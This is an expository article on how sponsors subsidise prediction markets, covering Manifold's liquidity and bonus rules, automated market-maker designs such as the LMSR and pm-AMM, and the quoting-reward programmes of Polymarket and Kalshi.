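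Manifold eventually addressed the problem with two rules. Users can no longer withdraw a subsidy, though they get back whatever remains when the market resolves. When a user or Manifold adds mana, the site releases it into the pool slowly and at random times, so a trader who subsidises and immediately bets is still betting against the old, thin pool. Manifold's page on these rules has no date, but Eliza's post links to a complaint from 9 October 2023 about unreleased mana, so gradual release was in place by then.

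Gradual release also blocks the manipulation that Hanson warned about when liquidity changes. Suppose an M100 pool stands at 50%, and 50% is right. A trader pushes the price to 90%, which costs her M67 on average. If somebody then adds M900 all at once, she can push the price back down against the bigger pool and make M365. Her net gain of almost M300 comes from the sponsor, though she only created an error and then removed it. If the M900 arrives in small random amounts, other traders have time to correct the price before most of the money has been added.

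The rule created a new problem, because a market could resolve before all of its subsidy had reached the pool. One creator added M5,500 to a market with several independent options, and the market resolved about half an hour later. The software deleted the part that hadn't yet reached the pool, which Eliza estimated at around M3,500.

### Bonuses from the house

For several years Manifold added its own mana to users' markets. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* describes a rule that added M20 to a yes-or-no market's pool for each new trader, up to 100 traders. Manifold later changed the bonus in its community guidelines to M20 for each of the first 50 traders and M5 for each one after that, up to 10,000. The creator got M5 for each of the first 50 traders and M1 for each one after that.

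The idea of growing the pool as traders arrived was a good one. If the pool holds M100 when the first trader corrects the price from 50% to 90%, she earns M40. She would have earned M440 if the M1,000 that the next 50 traders bring had been there from the start. McCluskey had argued for a growing pool a decade earlier and was pleased to see it work. He reasoned that early trades should move the price easily and the hundredth should move it less, because it probably adds less information. Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Liquidity Details* argues that predictably rising liquidity also makes people with the same information compete to sell it cheaply.

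Creators could also trade in their own markets. Eliza (2025) explains in *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* that at M5 per trader, a creator needed 20 traders to recover an M100 fee from bonuses alone. But four traders also brought M80 of Manifold's mana into the pool, which the creator could win by betting, often on a subject they knew better than anyone. Three or four traders were therefore often enough to break even. Eliza, who admits to having benefited, says that dozens of repetitive daily markets, or near-copies with one detail changed, swamped the site's feeds.

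Manifold responded by letting moderators switch off the bonuses for individual markets. The guidelines list grounds including spam, pure chance, near-duplicates, and questions that could only resolve one way. This made the worst cases less profitable, but someone had to judge each market, and creators kept the bonuses they had already received.

The bigger change came in spring 2024, when Manifold announced that it would stop adding up to M20 per trader and would raise the cost of creating a market (quoted in *Manifold exploring real cash prizes*). Abuse was probably not the main reason, since Manifold's *Why pivot* cites a failing business and a plan to offer cash prizes, which would turn every unit of mana into a liability. Subsidies that had looked free in play money could then cost the company real money. Austin Chen, the company's former chief executive, blamed "a loose monetary policy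 involving lots of printing mana for bonuses and subsidies" in a discussion under *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (2024).

Manifold later resumed paying creators, but at lower rates. By November 2025, a creator who spent M100 to create a market got M3 per trader, so she needed 34 traders to break even.

Manifold also briefly paid 5% annual interest on open positions, to encourage people to bet on questions that take years to resolve. It removed the interest in an update to its January post *New financial system* (2026), because users were creating fake markets to collect it. Like the bonus per trader, the interest paid for something that usually accompanies forecasting but that people could produce without it.

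### Reading the news first

Any market that is still open when the answer becomes public pays the first trader to act on it. If an M100 pool stands at 50% and the event has just happened, a trader can put up about M895 to take the price to 99% and make a profit of M90. The whole M90 is a correction payment, because the answer was already public.

Manifold encourages traders to act first on new public information, telling them in its FAQ that they can make a lot of mana this way. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that markets often stayed open until after someone had posted the answer in the comments, so traders could profit just by reading the page.

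Creators had little reason to care about losses to news traders while Manifold supplied most of the pool. After 2024 the money was their own, and many began closing their markets before the answer was due. One regular trader estimated that this cut his profits from trading on news by a factor of about ten. Making creators, who controlled the closing date, fund the pool therefore did more to reduce news trading than any other change.

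Closing a market early is a crude solution because it also stops people from trading on better information in the last hours. The July 2025 post argues that creators should be able to withdraw liquidity before an expected announcement and put it back later, leaving the market open but thin. The ban on withdrawals prevents this. Allowing only withdrawals scheduled in advance might work, since a creator couldn't bet and then decide to withdraw, and a staff member called the idea cool.

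### Do subsidies attract correction?

Everything so far assumes that traders will exploit a mispricing. Rasooly and Rozzi tested a similar assumption between December 2023 and April 2024. In each of 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, they randomly chose to buy YES shares until the price rose by five percentage points, buy NO shares until it fell by five, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again at 60 days.

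Right after the trades, the YES group was ten points above the NO group. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. It should have closed if traders were correcting errors promptly.

Some markets recovered more than others. After a week, markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had undone 47% of the shift, compared with 23% for the others. Markets with more traders than the median had undone 33%, compared with 17% for the rest. When markets were split by total trading volume instead, the figures were 31% and 19%. Most of these differences are statistically weak individually, and the one for total volume could easily be chance, though volume in the last 24 hours gave a clearer result. All the differences are in the direction the study's model predicted. Even the quarter of markets with the most traders had undone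 only 37% of the shift after a week.

The study excluded any market where a five-point move would have cost more than M200, so by the pool formula, someone who reversed the move could expect to make at most about M10, or ten cents. They would also have to find the market, notice that its price was five points off, and wait for it to resolve. It isn't very surprising that few people reversed the moves.

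Traders corrected a much larger error much faster. *PSA*, a LessWrong post about thin markets, quotes a test by the blogger Scott Alexander. With permission, he spent M200 to push a market about a scandal involving Manifold's chief executive from 4% to 95%. Forty minutes later it was back at 4%. Traders could win most of his M200 by correcting the price, and a 95% chance of scandal is hard to miss. Alexander said that a real manipulator might push a price by only a few percent, which is what Rasooly and Rozzi did.

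Besides the size of the reward, another possible explanation is that people treat the price as evidence and adjust their own beliefs towards it. In simulations, traders who ignored the price undid about 40% of a shock, and traders who fully adopted it undid nothing. A follow-up experiment on 110 markets, in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, gave broadly similar results. It doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the average shock cost $15.72 to create, so reversing one was still worth well under a dollar.

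A small error in the opening price may cost a sponsor little, but it may still be there two months later, and the sponsor can't tell it apart from a forecast. Correction was also most dependable where Metaculus already offered a free forecast, which is where a sponsor least needs a market. McCluskey saw the same slow correction in a market on whether a mining company's share price would reach $2 by the end of January 2024. In one week the number of trading days left fell from nine to two, which he thought should have cut the market's price by more than three-quarters. It fell by about 55%, and he blamed thinly spread attention.

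### Paying for attention instead

Someone from Manifold has said that, in their experience, a subsidy increases activity only if it makes the market one of the best trading opportunities on the site. Paying for views, so that more people see the question, was a much more effective way to pay for information. That fits the experiment, in which markets with more traders recovered faster, and McCluskey's experience in 2008, when hardly anyone knew that his contracts were subsidised. But it is one insider's impression without published figures, and views probably work best for questions that many people can already say something about. A question that needs a specialist may also need a bigger reward.

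In a proposal from Manifold's early days, a market's creator would fund a prize instead of adding liquidity to the pool. The reasoning was that extra liquidity only weakly encourages people to bet and makes a neglected market less accurate, because each trade moves the price less. Manifold would divide the prize among the winning bettors in proportion to their profits. If the prize were M1,000 and Alice won M50, Bob M20 and Charlie M30, they would get another M500, M200 and M300. A later version would have paid in dollars.

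The prize would be easier to advertise than a deeper pool, but it wouldn't make the price harder to move, and it would multiply whatever the market already pays for. In the example with an M100 pool, suppose one trader corrects the price from 50% to 90%, another does research and moves it to 98%, and the event happens. The first makes M66.67 and the second M19.05, so M778 of the M1,000 prize goes to the first trader. If the market had opened at 90%, the researcher would get the whole prize.

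The proposal also lists some of its own problems, such as bettors not knowing their share of the prize until the end, and people opening many accounts to use the free starting mana. A cheaper trick would need only two accounts. One buys YES shares, the other buys the same number of NO shares, and together they break even apart from fees. The winning account then has a profit on paper and a claim on the prize.

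## Market makers that control when and where they lose money

Market creators on Manifold always knew the most they could lose, but some were surprised that so much of it could go in the last few minutes to whoever read the answer first. The LMSR also caps the total loss without controlling when or at what prices it occurs. With b = $100 and an opening price of 0.5, a sponsor can lose at most $69.31, but she doesn't know whether she will lose it over a year of research or all at once after a press release, or how much of it will go on price moves near 50% and how much on moves from 95% to 99%. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, point out that earlier work on subsidised markets concentrated on limiting the total loss and did not address these questions. They and others have since designed market makers that let the sponsor choose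 how the loss is spread.

### The cost of a stale quote

*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) provides the measure that these designs use. It studies pools that trade one cryptocurrency for another and change their quotes only when somebody trades with them. If the price rises on a big exchange, arbitrageurs (people who profit from price differences between markets) buy from the pool at the old price until its quote catches up. The pool always does worse than a portfolio that makes the same trades at the exchange's current price, and the gap is called loss-versus-rebalancing, or LVR.

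For the LMSR it takes two steps to work out. Suppose the fair price of a YES share rises from p to p + dp. Under the LMSR, a trader has to buy about b × dp / (p(1 − p)) shares to move the quote that far. She pays p + dp/2 on average for shares that are now worth p + dp, so she gains dp/2 on each. Multiplying the two gives

LVR ≈ b (dp)² / (2p(1 − p)).

The relative entropy formula from the first section gives the same result for a small move. With b = $100, a move from 0.50 to 0.51 takes four shares and costs the sponsor 2 cents. A move from 0.90 to 0.91 costs about 6 cents, and one from 0.95 to 0.96 about 11 cents. Because the loss grows with the square of the move, a two-point jump costs about four times as much as a one-point jump.

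LVR can only go up, so a swing in the odds adds to it even if the swing reverses and, as in McCluskey's case, adds nothing to the sponsor's loss. Suppose the fair price goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and back. On the way up, traders buy 40.55 shares from the market maker for about $2 less than they are now worth. On the way down, traders sell them back for about $2 more than they are worth. That is $4.05 of LVR, but the sponsor breaks even because she was short 40.55 shares when their price fell by ten cents, which made her $4.05 by luck. The price could just as well have kept rising. Over many markets these lucky gains and losses average out to zero, and the LVR remains.

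If an LMSR market opens at the fair price and stays open until everybody knows the answer, its expected LVR is b times the entropy of the opening price, whatever path the price takes. With b = 100, that is $69.31 for a market that opens at 0.5 and $32.51 for one that opens at 0.9. Moallemi and colleagues use "pool value" to mean the pool's expected remaining loss from its current position. Without fees, a pool can avoid this loss only by not trading. The sponsor can choose only the pool's size and where along the price path it loses money.

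### Prices that have to end at 0 or 1

Choosing well requires some idea of how the price will move. *pm-AMM* (Moallemi and Robinson, 2024), a post published by the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, starts from a market on whether 1,001 coin tosses will produce more heads than tails. An early toss barely changes the odds. With three tosses left, each toss changes them a lot if the count is close and not at all if heads is forty ahead. So the price moves most near 50% and near the end.

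Their model replaces the coin tosses with a continuous random walk, which they call the score. YES pays if the score is above zero at the end. If the current lead is Z, the score's volatility is σ and the remaining time is T − t, the fair price is

p = Φ(Z / (σ√(T − t))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under a bell curve to the left of a given point. The random price moves at any moment have a size proportional to φ(z)/√(T − t), where φ is the height of the bell curve and z is the point at which Φ(z) = p. Moallemi and Robinson then look for a market maker whose LVR is the same fraction of its pool value at every price. They call this property uniformity. The solution has a pool value of L × φ(z), where L sets the size of the pool. If the pool holds x YES shares and y NO shares, each trade must satisfy

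(y − x) Φ((y − x)/L) + L φ((y − x)/L) − y = 0.

This is the static pm-AMM. Its price is simply Φ((y − x)/L).

Not every question behaves like a score. In their 2026 paper, Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu cover any continuous price that drifts neither up nor down on average and ends at 0 or 1, which mathematicians call a win-martingale. They require only that the size of the moves splits into a part that depends on the price, G(p), and a part that depends on the date, 1/h(t). A market maker with pool value V(p) is then uniform if

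½ × |V″(p)| × G(p)² = α × V(p)

for some constant α. The term V″ measures how many shares the market maker trades when the price moves. The condition therefore says that where the price jumps around more, the market maker must offer fewer shares per dollar of pool value. The paper proves that every price process in this family has a uniform market maker. It also proves the converse, that any well-behaved market maker is uniform for some process.

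The constant-product formula, which Manifold uses in its simplest form, is uniform when G = p(1 − p). This is how a price moves when traders receive a steady stream of small, independent clues. The LMSR is uniform for a less familiar process, in which G = √(p(1 − p)H(p)) and H is the entropy. So which formula spreads a sponsor's losses evenly depends on the kind of question the market is about.

The differences are smaller than one might expect. The table applies the three formulas to a market that follows the score model and shows a pool's expected loss over the next 1% of the remaining time, as a share of the pool's remaining value.

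| Current price | Static pm-AMM | LMSR | Constant product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50% | 0.46% | 0.32% |
| 0.90 | 0.50% | 0.53% | 0.48% |
| 0.99 | 0.50% | 0.64% | 0.91% |
| 0.999 | 0.50% | 0.72% | 1.42% |

Moallemi and Robinson say that the LMSR and the constant-product formula both lose heavily at extreme prices. This is right for the constant-product formula, whose loss rate grows without limit, but the LMSR's rate only approaches twice the pm-AMM's. These rates are percentages of a pool that shrinks as the price nears 0 or 1. In dollars, an LMSR with b = $100 loses 32 cents in that time at a price of 0.50, but less than 4 cents at 0.99.

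### A basketball game from start to finish

In a market on whether the home team will win a 48-minute basketball game between equal teams, a static pm-AMM might open at 0.5 with a pool worth $100. According to Paradigm's *pm-AMM* post, the pool's expected value is proportional to the square root of the time left. It is therefore $70.71 at halftime and $50 at the start of the final quarter, so the pool loses as much on average in the last 12 minutes as in the first 36.

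Moallemi and Robinson's remedy is the dynamic pm-AMM, which replaces L in the formula with L√(T − t), so the pool gradually returns shares to the sponsor as t approaches T. The table tracks both versions and an LMSR with b set to about $144, so that its pool is also worth $100 at the start. All figures are expected values.

| Minutes left | LMSR pool | Static pm-AMM pool | Dynamic pm-AMM pool | Already returned to the dynamic sponsor | Lost by the dynamic sponsor |
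|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 24 | $72.13 | $70.71 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 12 | $51.50 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| 3 | $25.93 | $25.00 | $6.25 | $46.88 | $46.88 |
| 0 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The dynamic sponsor loses about $1.04 a minute throughout and gets half her money back. In the last three minutes she loses about $3, compared with $25 for the static pool.

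The pool's value varies much more in individual games than the averages do. If the home team's halftime lead puts the price at 0.9, the static pool is worth $44. If the visitors then draw level, it's worth $100 again. Whoever wins, the pool ends up worth nothing, because by then traders have bought all its winning shares and left it holding losing ones.

The LMSR and static columns are nearly identical, so making the loss uniform across prices does very little to control its timing. The schedule is what matters. But the dynamic pool saves money by offering less liquidity, as Moallemi and Robinson acknowledge. They add that a real pool may not want to withdraw liquidity late, when ordinary trading and fee income may be rising. For a fair comparison, a sponsor willing to lose $100 could open a dynamic pool with $200, which would be deeper than the static pool for the first three quarters of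 the market's life and thinner in the last.

A developer, Mattdgn, in *pm-AMM*, has built the dynamic version on the test network of Solana, a blockchain.

### Choosing the schedule

In the 2026 paper, the sponsor can spread her expected losses evenly over time or choose another schedule. She picks a target D(t), the fraction of her starting money that she expects to have lost by time t, and the paper gives a formula for how much liquidity to provide at each moment to meet that target. For a market that follows the score model, liquidity must be proportional to √(T − t) × D′(t), where D′(t) is her target rate of loss.

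The pool's size limits how fast it can lose money, and so limits the target a sponsor can set. In the score model, a sponsor who wants a constant rate of loss and adds no money later can lose at most half her starting stake, which is what the dynamic pm-AMM does. One of the paper's examples loses a quarter of the stake at a constant rate. Another loses the same amount, but two-thirds of it in the first half of the market's life. A sponsor who has to make a decision halfway through would want something like the second schedule, since information she pays for after the decision is useless to her.

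Both schedules assume that the sponsor knows how quickly news will arrive. Moallemi and Robinson warn that soccer fits their model worse than basketball, because goals are rare, and that a market on whether an earthquake will happen before some date doesn't fit at all. If the price stays flat for months and then jumps to 1, the entire loss on that jump falls on one day, regardless of the schedule.

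*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) proposes adjusting the schedule during the market. Its market maker blends several pricing formulas, some deep and some thin, and changes the mixture as trading proceeds to balance low trading costs against the risk of holding a large position. Nobody has to guess the pace of news in advance, but the market maker still reacts to trading, which may be heavy for reasons that don't interest the sponsor. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) suggests spreading a fixed budget according to when evidence arrives, and judging the result by how informative the prices are instead of by the market maker's profit. In that paper's simulations, perfecting the liquidity first improved the market's score by 0.37, while perfecting it after everything else added nothing. Better information had the opposite pattern, adding 0.09 when it came first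 and 0.33 when it came last. A lack of liquidity seems to limit the market until traders can act on what they know, after which adding more helps little.

### Who gets the evenly spread money?

LVR is a flawed guide to spending because it counts every stale quote alike. A trader who copies a number from a public feed earns as much as one who spends a month on research if both move the price equally far.

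This hardly matters in Milionis and colleagues' original setting, because the fair price is visible on another exchange and everything a pool loses goes to people who read it there. They measure losses to traders who know the current market price, and say that losses to traders who know something about future prices are much harder to quantify. A prediction market usually has no such exchange to copy. Moallemi and colleagues therefore define the fair price as the one known to traders with the relevant signal, whether that signal is public, like a scoreboard, or secret. They treat LVR as the subsidy for bringing that information into the market.

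In a basketball game, the score that the pm-AMM's model relies on is public. Suppose the final margin between equal teams has a standard deviation of 12 points, and the home team leads by six at halftime. The model gives it a Φ(6/8.49), or 76%, chance of winning, and anyone who knows the score can calculate the same figure. The sponsor's losses, however steady, go to people watching the game, probably those with the fastest video feed. So the pm-AMM works as intended in this market, but the sponsor learns very little from it. Other scores are harder to observe. For an election market, Moallemi and Robinson suggest using the gap between the numbers of people who intend to vote for each candidate. A trader who pays for a private poll of those voters adds information, but the formula would pay her the same as someone watching the basketball game.

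A market on whether a bill will become law this year shows how much the distinction can matter. The market uses an LMSR with b = $100 and opens at a fair price of 0.5. In June, a committee vote moves the public estimate to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. A trader then phones legislators. If the estimate is 0.8, her calls raise her belief to 0.95 three times out of four and lower it to 0.35 otherwise. If the estimate is 0.2, they lower her belief to 0.05 three times out of four and raise it to 0.65 otherwise. Everyone learns the result at the end of the year.

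| Source of the price move | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| The committee's vote | $19.27 |
| The phone calls | $18.97 |
| The final result | $31.07 |

All three payments are LVR, and they add up to the full $69.31. Only the 27% paid for the phone calls buys information the sponsor couldn't have read for free. A uniform design could pay out the same sum at a constant rate, but the sponsor still wouldn't know which payments bought that information.

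Moallemi and colleagues give several reasons for uniformity. It makes the budget easy to follow, since the pool loses a known fraction of its value however the price moves. It minimises the worst loss rate, relative to pool value, across all prices. And if many people fund the pool, nobody gains by withdrawing at prices where the loss rate is high and returning where it is low. This last reason is strong for a public pool but irrelevant to a single sponsor who has committed her money. Moallemi and colleagues present uniformity as a baseline, and say that a sponsor who cares more about some prices, such as those near 50% where a decision could go either way, can weight the condition to spend more there. But weighting by price can't separate the committee's vote from the phone calls, because both can happen at the same price.

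Uniformity also requires the market to open at the fair price. If the fair price is 0.9 and a $100 static pm-AMM opens at 0.5, the first trader expects to earn $56 by correcting the price. The trader would expect to earn $53 from an LMSR pool of equal value and $40 from a constant-product pool. The pm-AMM loses the most on this error because it puts more of its shares near 50%.

### Not paying for what everyone is about to know

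Four of the five payments in the examples so far (one for the basketball game, one for the bad opening price and three for the stages of the bill) were for public information. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan, 2014) addresses this by lowering the reward for a piece of information as its value to the sponsor falls.

The motivating example is a Winter Olympics market that covers both whether Norway wins gold in the men's moguls, a skiing event, and how many golds Norway wins overall. Just after the moguls final, someone in the stands can buy the winning shares before the operator enters the result. Closing the whole market would prevent this, but it would also stop traders from using information about the figure skating.

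The proposed market maker instead changes its pricing formula just before the result, without knowing what the result will be. In the simplest case, with two unrelated contracts, it starts charging $1 for each share that pays $1 if Norway wins the moguls, and paying nothing for shares that traders sell back. A spectator who knows that Norway won can buy at $1 and collect $1, which moves the displayed price to 1 without anyone profiting from the trade. Trading in the other contract continues on the same terms as before.

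When contracts are related, the market maker also keeps its conditional prices for each possible result, so the total-medals market moves to the right price as soon as someone reports the moguls winner. Dudík and colleagues prove exactly when such a switch is possible. It is impossible, for example, when there are two events and the news will reveal only how many of them Norway won, because no pricing formula then meets all their conditions.

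In the bill example, a sponsor could run one market on both the committee's vote and the bill's passage. It would have one price for passage if the committee votes yes and another if it votes no. Switching formulas just before the vote would save the $19.27, and making the phone calls would still earn $18.97, because the switch doesn't change the reward for other information. Closing the market before the final result would save the remaining $31.07. The sponsor would need the conditional prices to be accurate before the vote, and covering four outcomes instead of two raises her maximum loss (to $138.63 if all four start at equal prices). McCluskey could have used the same method on election night in 2008, when his program paid traders for the news of who had won.

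Some information loses its value gradually. Dudík and colleagues mention a market on whether unemployment will fall below 5.8% by the end of 2015, which becomes less useful to a government as the year runs out, leaving less time to act. The market maker can respond by shrinking its liquidity parameter, b. If it cuts b from $100 to $50 and halves its count of shares sold, the price stays the same, but traders then earn half as much for moving the price by the same amount. Different parts of a linked market can follow different timetables, and the sponsor's maximum loss doesn't rise. Falling liquidity is also harder to exploit than the rising liquidity that Hanson warned about, because a manipulator has to push the price while the market is deep and trade it back once the market is thin.

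The main limitation is that the sponsor has to announce in advance what will become public and when. That is easy for a medal ceremony or a committee's vote on a fixed date. The market maker cannot adjust for a surprise resignation, so the first trader to see the headline is paid in full.

### Market makers that learn from trades

A market maker could try to detect when its own price is stale. Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, built one that represents its estimate of the true value as a bell curve and updates it after every trade. It sets its buying and selling prices so that it expects to break even, given what the trade would reveal. If someone is willing to buy at 60, for example, the value is probably higher than the market maker had estimated, and the price of 60 already allows for that. A trader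 who asks for a quote and then doesn't trade also gives it some information about the value.

After a long quiet period, earlier versions of this program had so little uncertainty about their price that they hardly reacted to real news. Brahma and colleagues' program checks whether its last few trades would have been more likely if its uncertainty had been twice as large. This is usually true after a run of buyers, so the program doubles its uncertainty, widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, and moves its price faster.

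In 1,000 simulated markets with occasional moderate jumps in the true value, the Bayesian market maker earned an average of 2,081 units of play currency, while an LMSR with similar trading costs lost 2,457. Its price was also closer to the true value, with a typical error of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.4 for the LMSR. When the value could jump anywhere on the scale, the Bayesian market maker still did better on average, but its worst loss was 50,184, compared with 8,384 for the LMSR, whose losses were capped at about 8,664.

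Brahma and colleagues then ran six live experiments in which groups of 9 to 17 students traded with both market makers at the same time. The Bayesian one made more money in five of the six. In one experiment, which comes close to a public feed, all nine students watched the same random walk on a projector. The payoff depended on the walk's final tally, and the walk's odds changed without warning halfway through. The LMSR lost 1,511 and the Bayesian market maker gained 8,973. Late in the session, the Bayesian market maker's typical error was 6.8 points, compared with 16.5 for the LMSR.

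A sponsor should be careful with this result, because when the market maker earns money, traders as a group lose it. The students risked only small gift certificates or extra credit, and in another session one student willing to buy at 100 supplied about 30,000 of the market maker's profit of 47,232. With real money and only well-informed traders, no one would take those losses, and a market maker that had to break even would have to quote prices so far apart that trading stopped, which is the problem the subsidy was meant to solve. Brahma and colleagues also say that they don't yet know how easily someone who understood the program could mislead it. The program also responds the same way to a run of buyers whether they are acting on research or on headlines.

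### Getting the money back through fees

A sponsor may care less about who gets her money if she can recover it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Market Seed Capital Recovery from Noise-Dominant Flow*, study a fee that depends on the direction of the trade. Besides raising revenue, fees usually drive away people with information. But if most of the uninformed money is on one side, as when a hometown crowd bets on its own team, charging only that side can raise more revenue than an equal fee on both sides, without deterring more informed orders.

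The paper models the first group of traders to arrive at an LMSR that opens at 0.5. The sponsor puts up her maximum loss, b ln 2, as seed money, and the paper estimates how many potential orders she needs before she can expect fees to repay it. In the main simulation, she needs about 56 with the one-sided fee, 22.84% fewer than the roughly 72 she needs with the equal fee. That simulation assumes that informed orders are equally common on both sides and that uninformed orders are nine times as common on one side as on the other.

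The result depends heavily on this imbalance, and the gain is below 0.01% when the two sides are almost the same. In the main simulation, the sponsor must also pick the right side about 60% of the time to do better than an equal fee. If she always charges the wrong side, she needs 78% more traffic than the equal fee requires. A sponsor who wants a 95% chance of recovering her money, instead of recovering it on average, needs more traffic under either fee, and the advantage of the one-sided fee shrinks to 16%. All of these results come from simulations, with no data from real markets.

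Hometown crowds mostly trade on popular questions, where a sponsor has the least need to pay for a market. An obscure question about a supplier or a bill in committee may attract no uninformed traders, and the fee would then fall on the informed traders the sponsor wanted to attract. The paper also points out that traders can reduce the fee by splitting their orders. Because the fee grows with the square of an order's size, a trader who splits one order into ten equal pieces pays a tenth as much in total.

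## Polymarket and Kalshi: paying traders to post quotes

An exchange can subsidise a market by paying its customers to make markets instead of running its own market maker. Polymarket and Kalshi both reward traders for keeping offers to buy and sell near the current price, even if nobody accepts those offers. Polymarket adopted this method after trying an automated market maker that its users had to fund.

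### Why Polymarket gave up its market maker

When Polymarket launched in 2020, it used the constant-product formula, like Manifold's simplest markets. Anyone could put money into a market's pool and collect a share of the trading fees, typically 2%. Singh (2025), in *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, compared those fees with the pools' losses in markets that ran between October 2020 and November 2024. On average, losses exceeded fees at every level of trading volume. The person who collected the most in fees, about $131,000, lost about $489,000. (Singh compares each pool with simply holding its shares, so this isn't quite LVR, but the cause is the same.)

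Among funders who earned at least $10 in fees, 37% made a profit. The successful ones mostly joined late, when one outcome was trading at around 75 to 80 cents, and left before the result. Others seem to have watched for incoming trades, added money just before one and removed it straight afterwards. Singh counted about 30,000 cases in which someone added money and withdrew it all within five minutes, earning about $15,000 in fees. People who left their money in the pool bore the losses and had to share the fees.

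By the end of 2022 Polymarket had moved to an order book, where traders post offers to buy (bids) or sell (asks) shares at prices they choose. Each offer stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. The trader who posts the offer is the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker. If the highest bid for YES is 49 cents and the lowest ask is 51 cents, the spread is 2 cents and the midpoint, which usually serves as the market's forecast, is 50 cents. Polymarket shows an offer to buy NO at 49 cents as an offer to sell YES at 51 cents, because a YES share and a NO share together always pay $1.

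A maker can cancel her quote when she sees news coming, while an automated market maker has to honour its quote until somebody trades. Singh found that 76% of regular makers on the order book made money from trading, before rewards. He counted only people who had bought and sold at least twice in each of five or more markets, and he valued their leftover shares at the last traded price, so the figure is probably too high, but the gap between 76% and 37% is still large.

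### What earns a reward

An order book needs quotes to work, so Polymarket pays traders to post them. It adapted its payment formula from dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The first version paid weekly in UMA, a cryptocurrency token, according to *An In-Depth Overview of Polymarket's Market Making Rewards Program*.

The current rules are in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*. Nobody has to apply. Once a minute, at a random moment, Polymarket scores every order that is large enough and close enough to the midpoint:

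score = size × ((v − s)/v)²

Here s is the order's distance from the midpoint and v is the greatest distance that counts, both in cents. If v is 3, an order one cent away scores four-ninths of its size, and an order two cents away scores one-ninth. Polymarket can also multiply the score while a game is in progress. It adds up each trader's scores separately for the two sides of the market and counts the smaller total. A trader who quotes only one side gets a third of her score, or nothing if the midpoint is below 10% or above 90%. Polymarket then divides the day's pool among traders in proportion to their average shares of the scores, but makes no payment under $1.

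Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* is open to most ordinary US members but not to employees or affiliates. Kalshi checks the order book once a second, and a second counts only if the orders on each side add up to at least the Target Size, which Kalshi sets between 100 and 20,000 contracts. An order's credit depends on its size and its distance from a reference price. Kalshi finds that price by counting orders from the best one down until they add up to a fifth of the Target Size, so a tiny order at the top of the book can't set it. Orders at the reference price or better get full credit, and each step further away multiplies the credit by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, an order two steps away counts for a quarter of its size. The rules also allow a factor of 1, in which case distance makes no difference.

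Kalshi also signs agreements with professional market makers. In a filing with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the US, Kalshi required participants to quote both sides continuously during set hours, with a maximum spread and a minimum size. Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, members with such an agreement bid in an auction, naming the smallest reward they would accept. In June 2026, Kalshi listed one or two providers for each of nine groups of markets, including New York's hourly weather and Donald Trump's posts on Truth Social. The auction is a sensible way to avoid overpaying, but with so few providers the bids may not be very competitive.

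The sums have grown quickly. Singh traced about $9.3 million in Polymarket rewards between November 2023 and July 2025, with a peak of $242,400 in one week in late 2024. In April 2026, according to an earlier version of its *Liquidity Rewards*, Polymarket set aside more than $5 million for sports and esports. Each English Premier League match had a pool of $10,000, and each Champions League quarter-final $24,000. In August Polymarket offered up to $1 million more for markets on cryptocurrency prices over the next few minutes or hours, with more than half for five-minute markets. Kalshi pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day.

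### A day's pay

Suppose Polymarket offers $100 a day on a market with a midpoint of 50 cents and a v of 3. Carol offers to buy 1,000 YES shares at 49 cents and to sell 1,000 at 51. She scores 444 on each side. Dan makes the same offers at 48 and 52 cents and scores 111. If they are the only two makers and nothing changes all day, Carol gets $80 and Dan gets $20.

Carol can make her offer to sell YES by bidding 49 cents for 1,000 NO shares, so her two quotes tie up $980. She earns the reward even if nobody trades with her, so she does best in a market where nothing is going to happen. Her return of 8% a day should attract competitors. If nine more people post the same quotes, each of the ten gets just under $10. The market is then about ten times as deep, but the price is no more informative than before. Polymarket still pays $100, whereas a sponsor who runs an LMSR loses nothing on a day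 when the price doesn't move.

Suppose a court is due to rule at noon, and the ruling makes a YES share worth 60 cents. If Carol leaves her quotes up, the first person to read the ruling buys her 1,000 shares at 51 cents, and she loses $90. If she cancels ten minutes before the ruling and comes back once the price has settled, she misses ten of the day's 1,440 samples, which costs her 56 cents in rewards.

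If Dan leaves too, even that small penalty disappears, because Polymarket's formula divides the whole pool in proportion to the scores traders earned. Carol still gets $80 and Dan $20. Kalshi pays less when quotes are missing. In its example, a trader with a 20% share of a $100 pool gets $16 instead of $20 because the book was deep enough on both sides only 80% of the time. But ten minutes' absence would cut a $100 daily pool by just 69 cents. Both exchanges pay for time spent quoting, although makers' losses are concentrated in a few minutes.

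This weakens the best theoretical argument for the rewards, that they should bring back the quotes near the midpoint that makers withhold in Zang and colleagues' model. Those quotes help informed traders only if makers leave them up while somebody knows something they don't. Makers can withdraw their quotes at little cost before a scheduled ruling but not before a surprise, when a trader with private research can still find quotes to trade against. The rewards therefore probably work best for information that arrives unexpectedly, which is also the kind that Dudík and colleagues' market maker can't adjust for.

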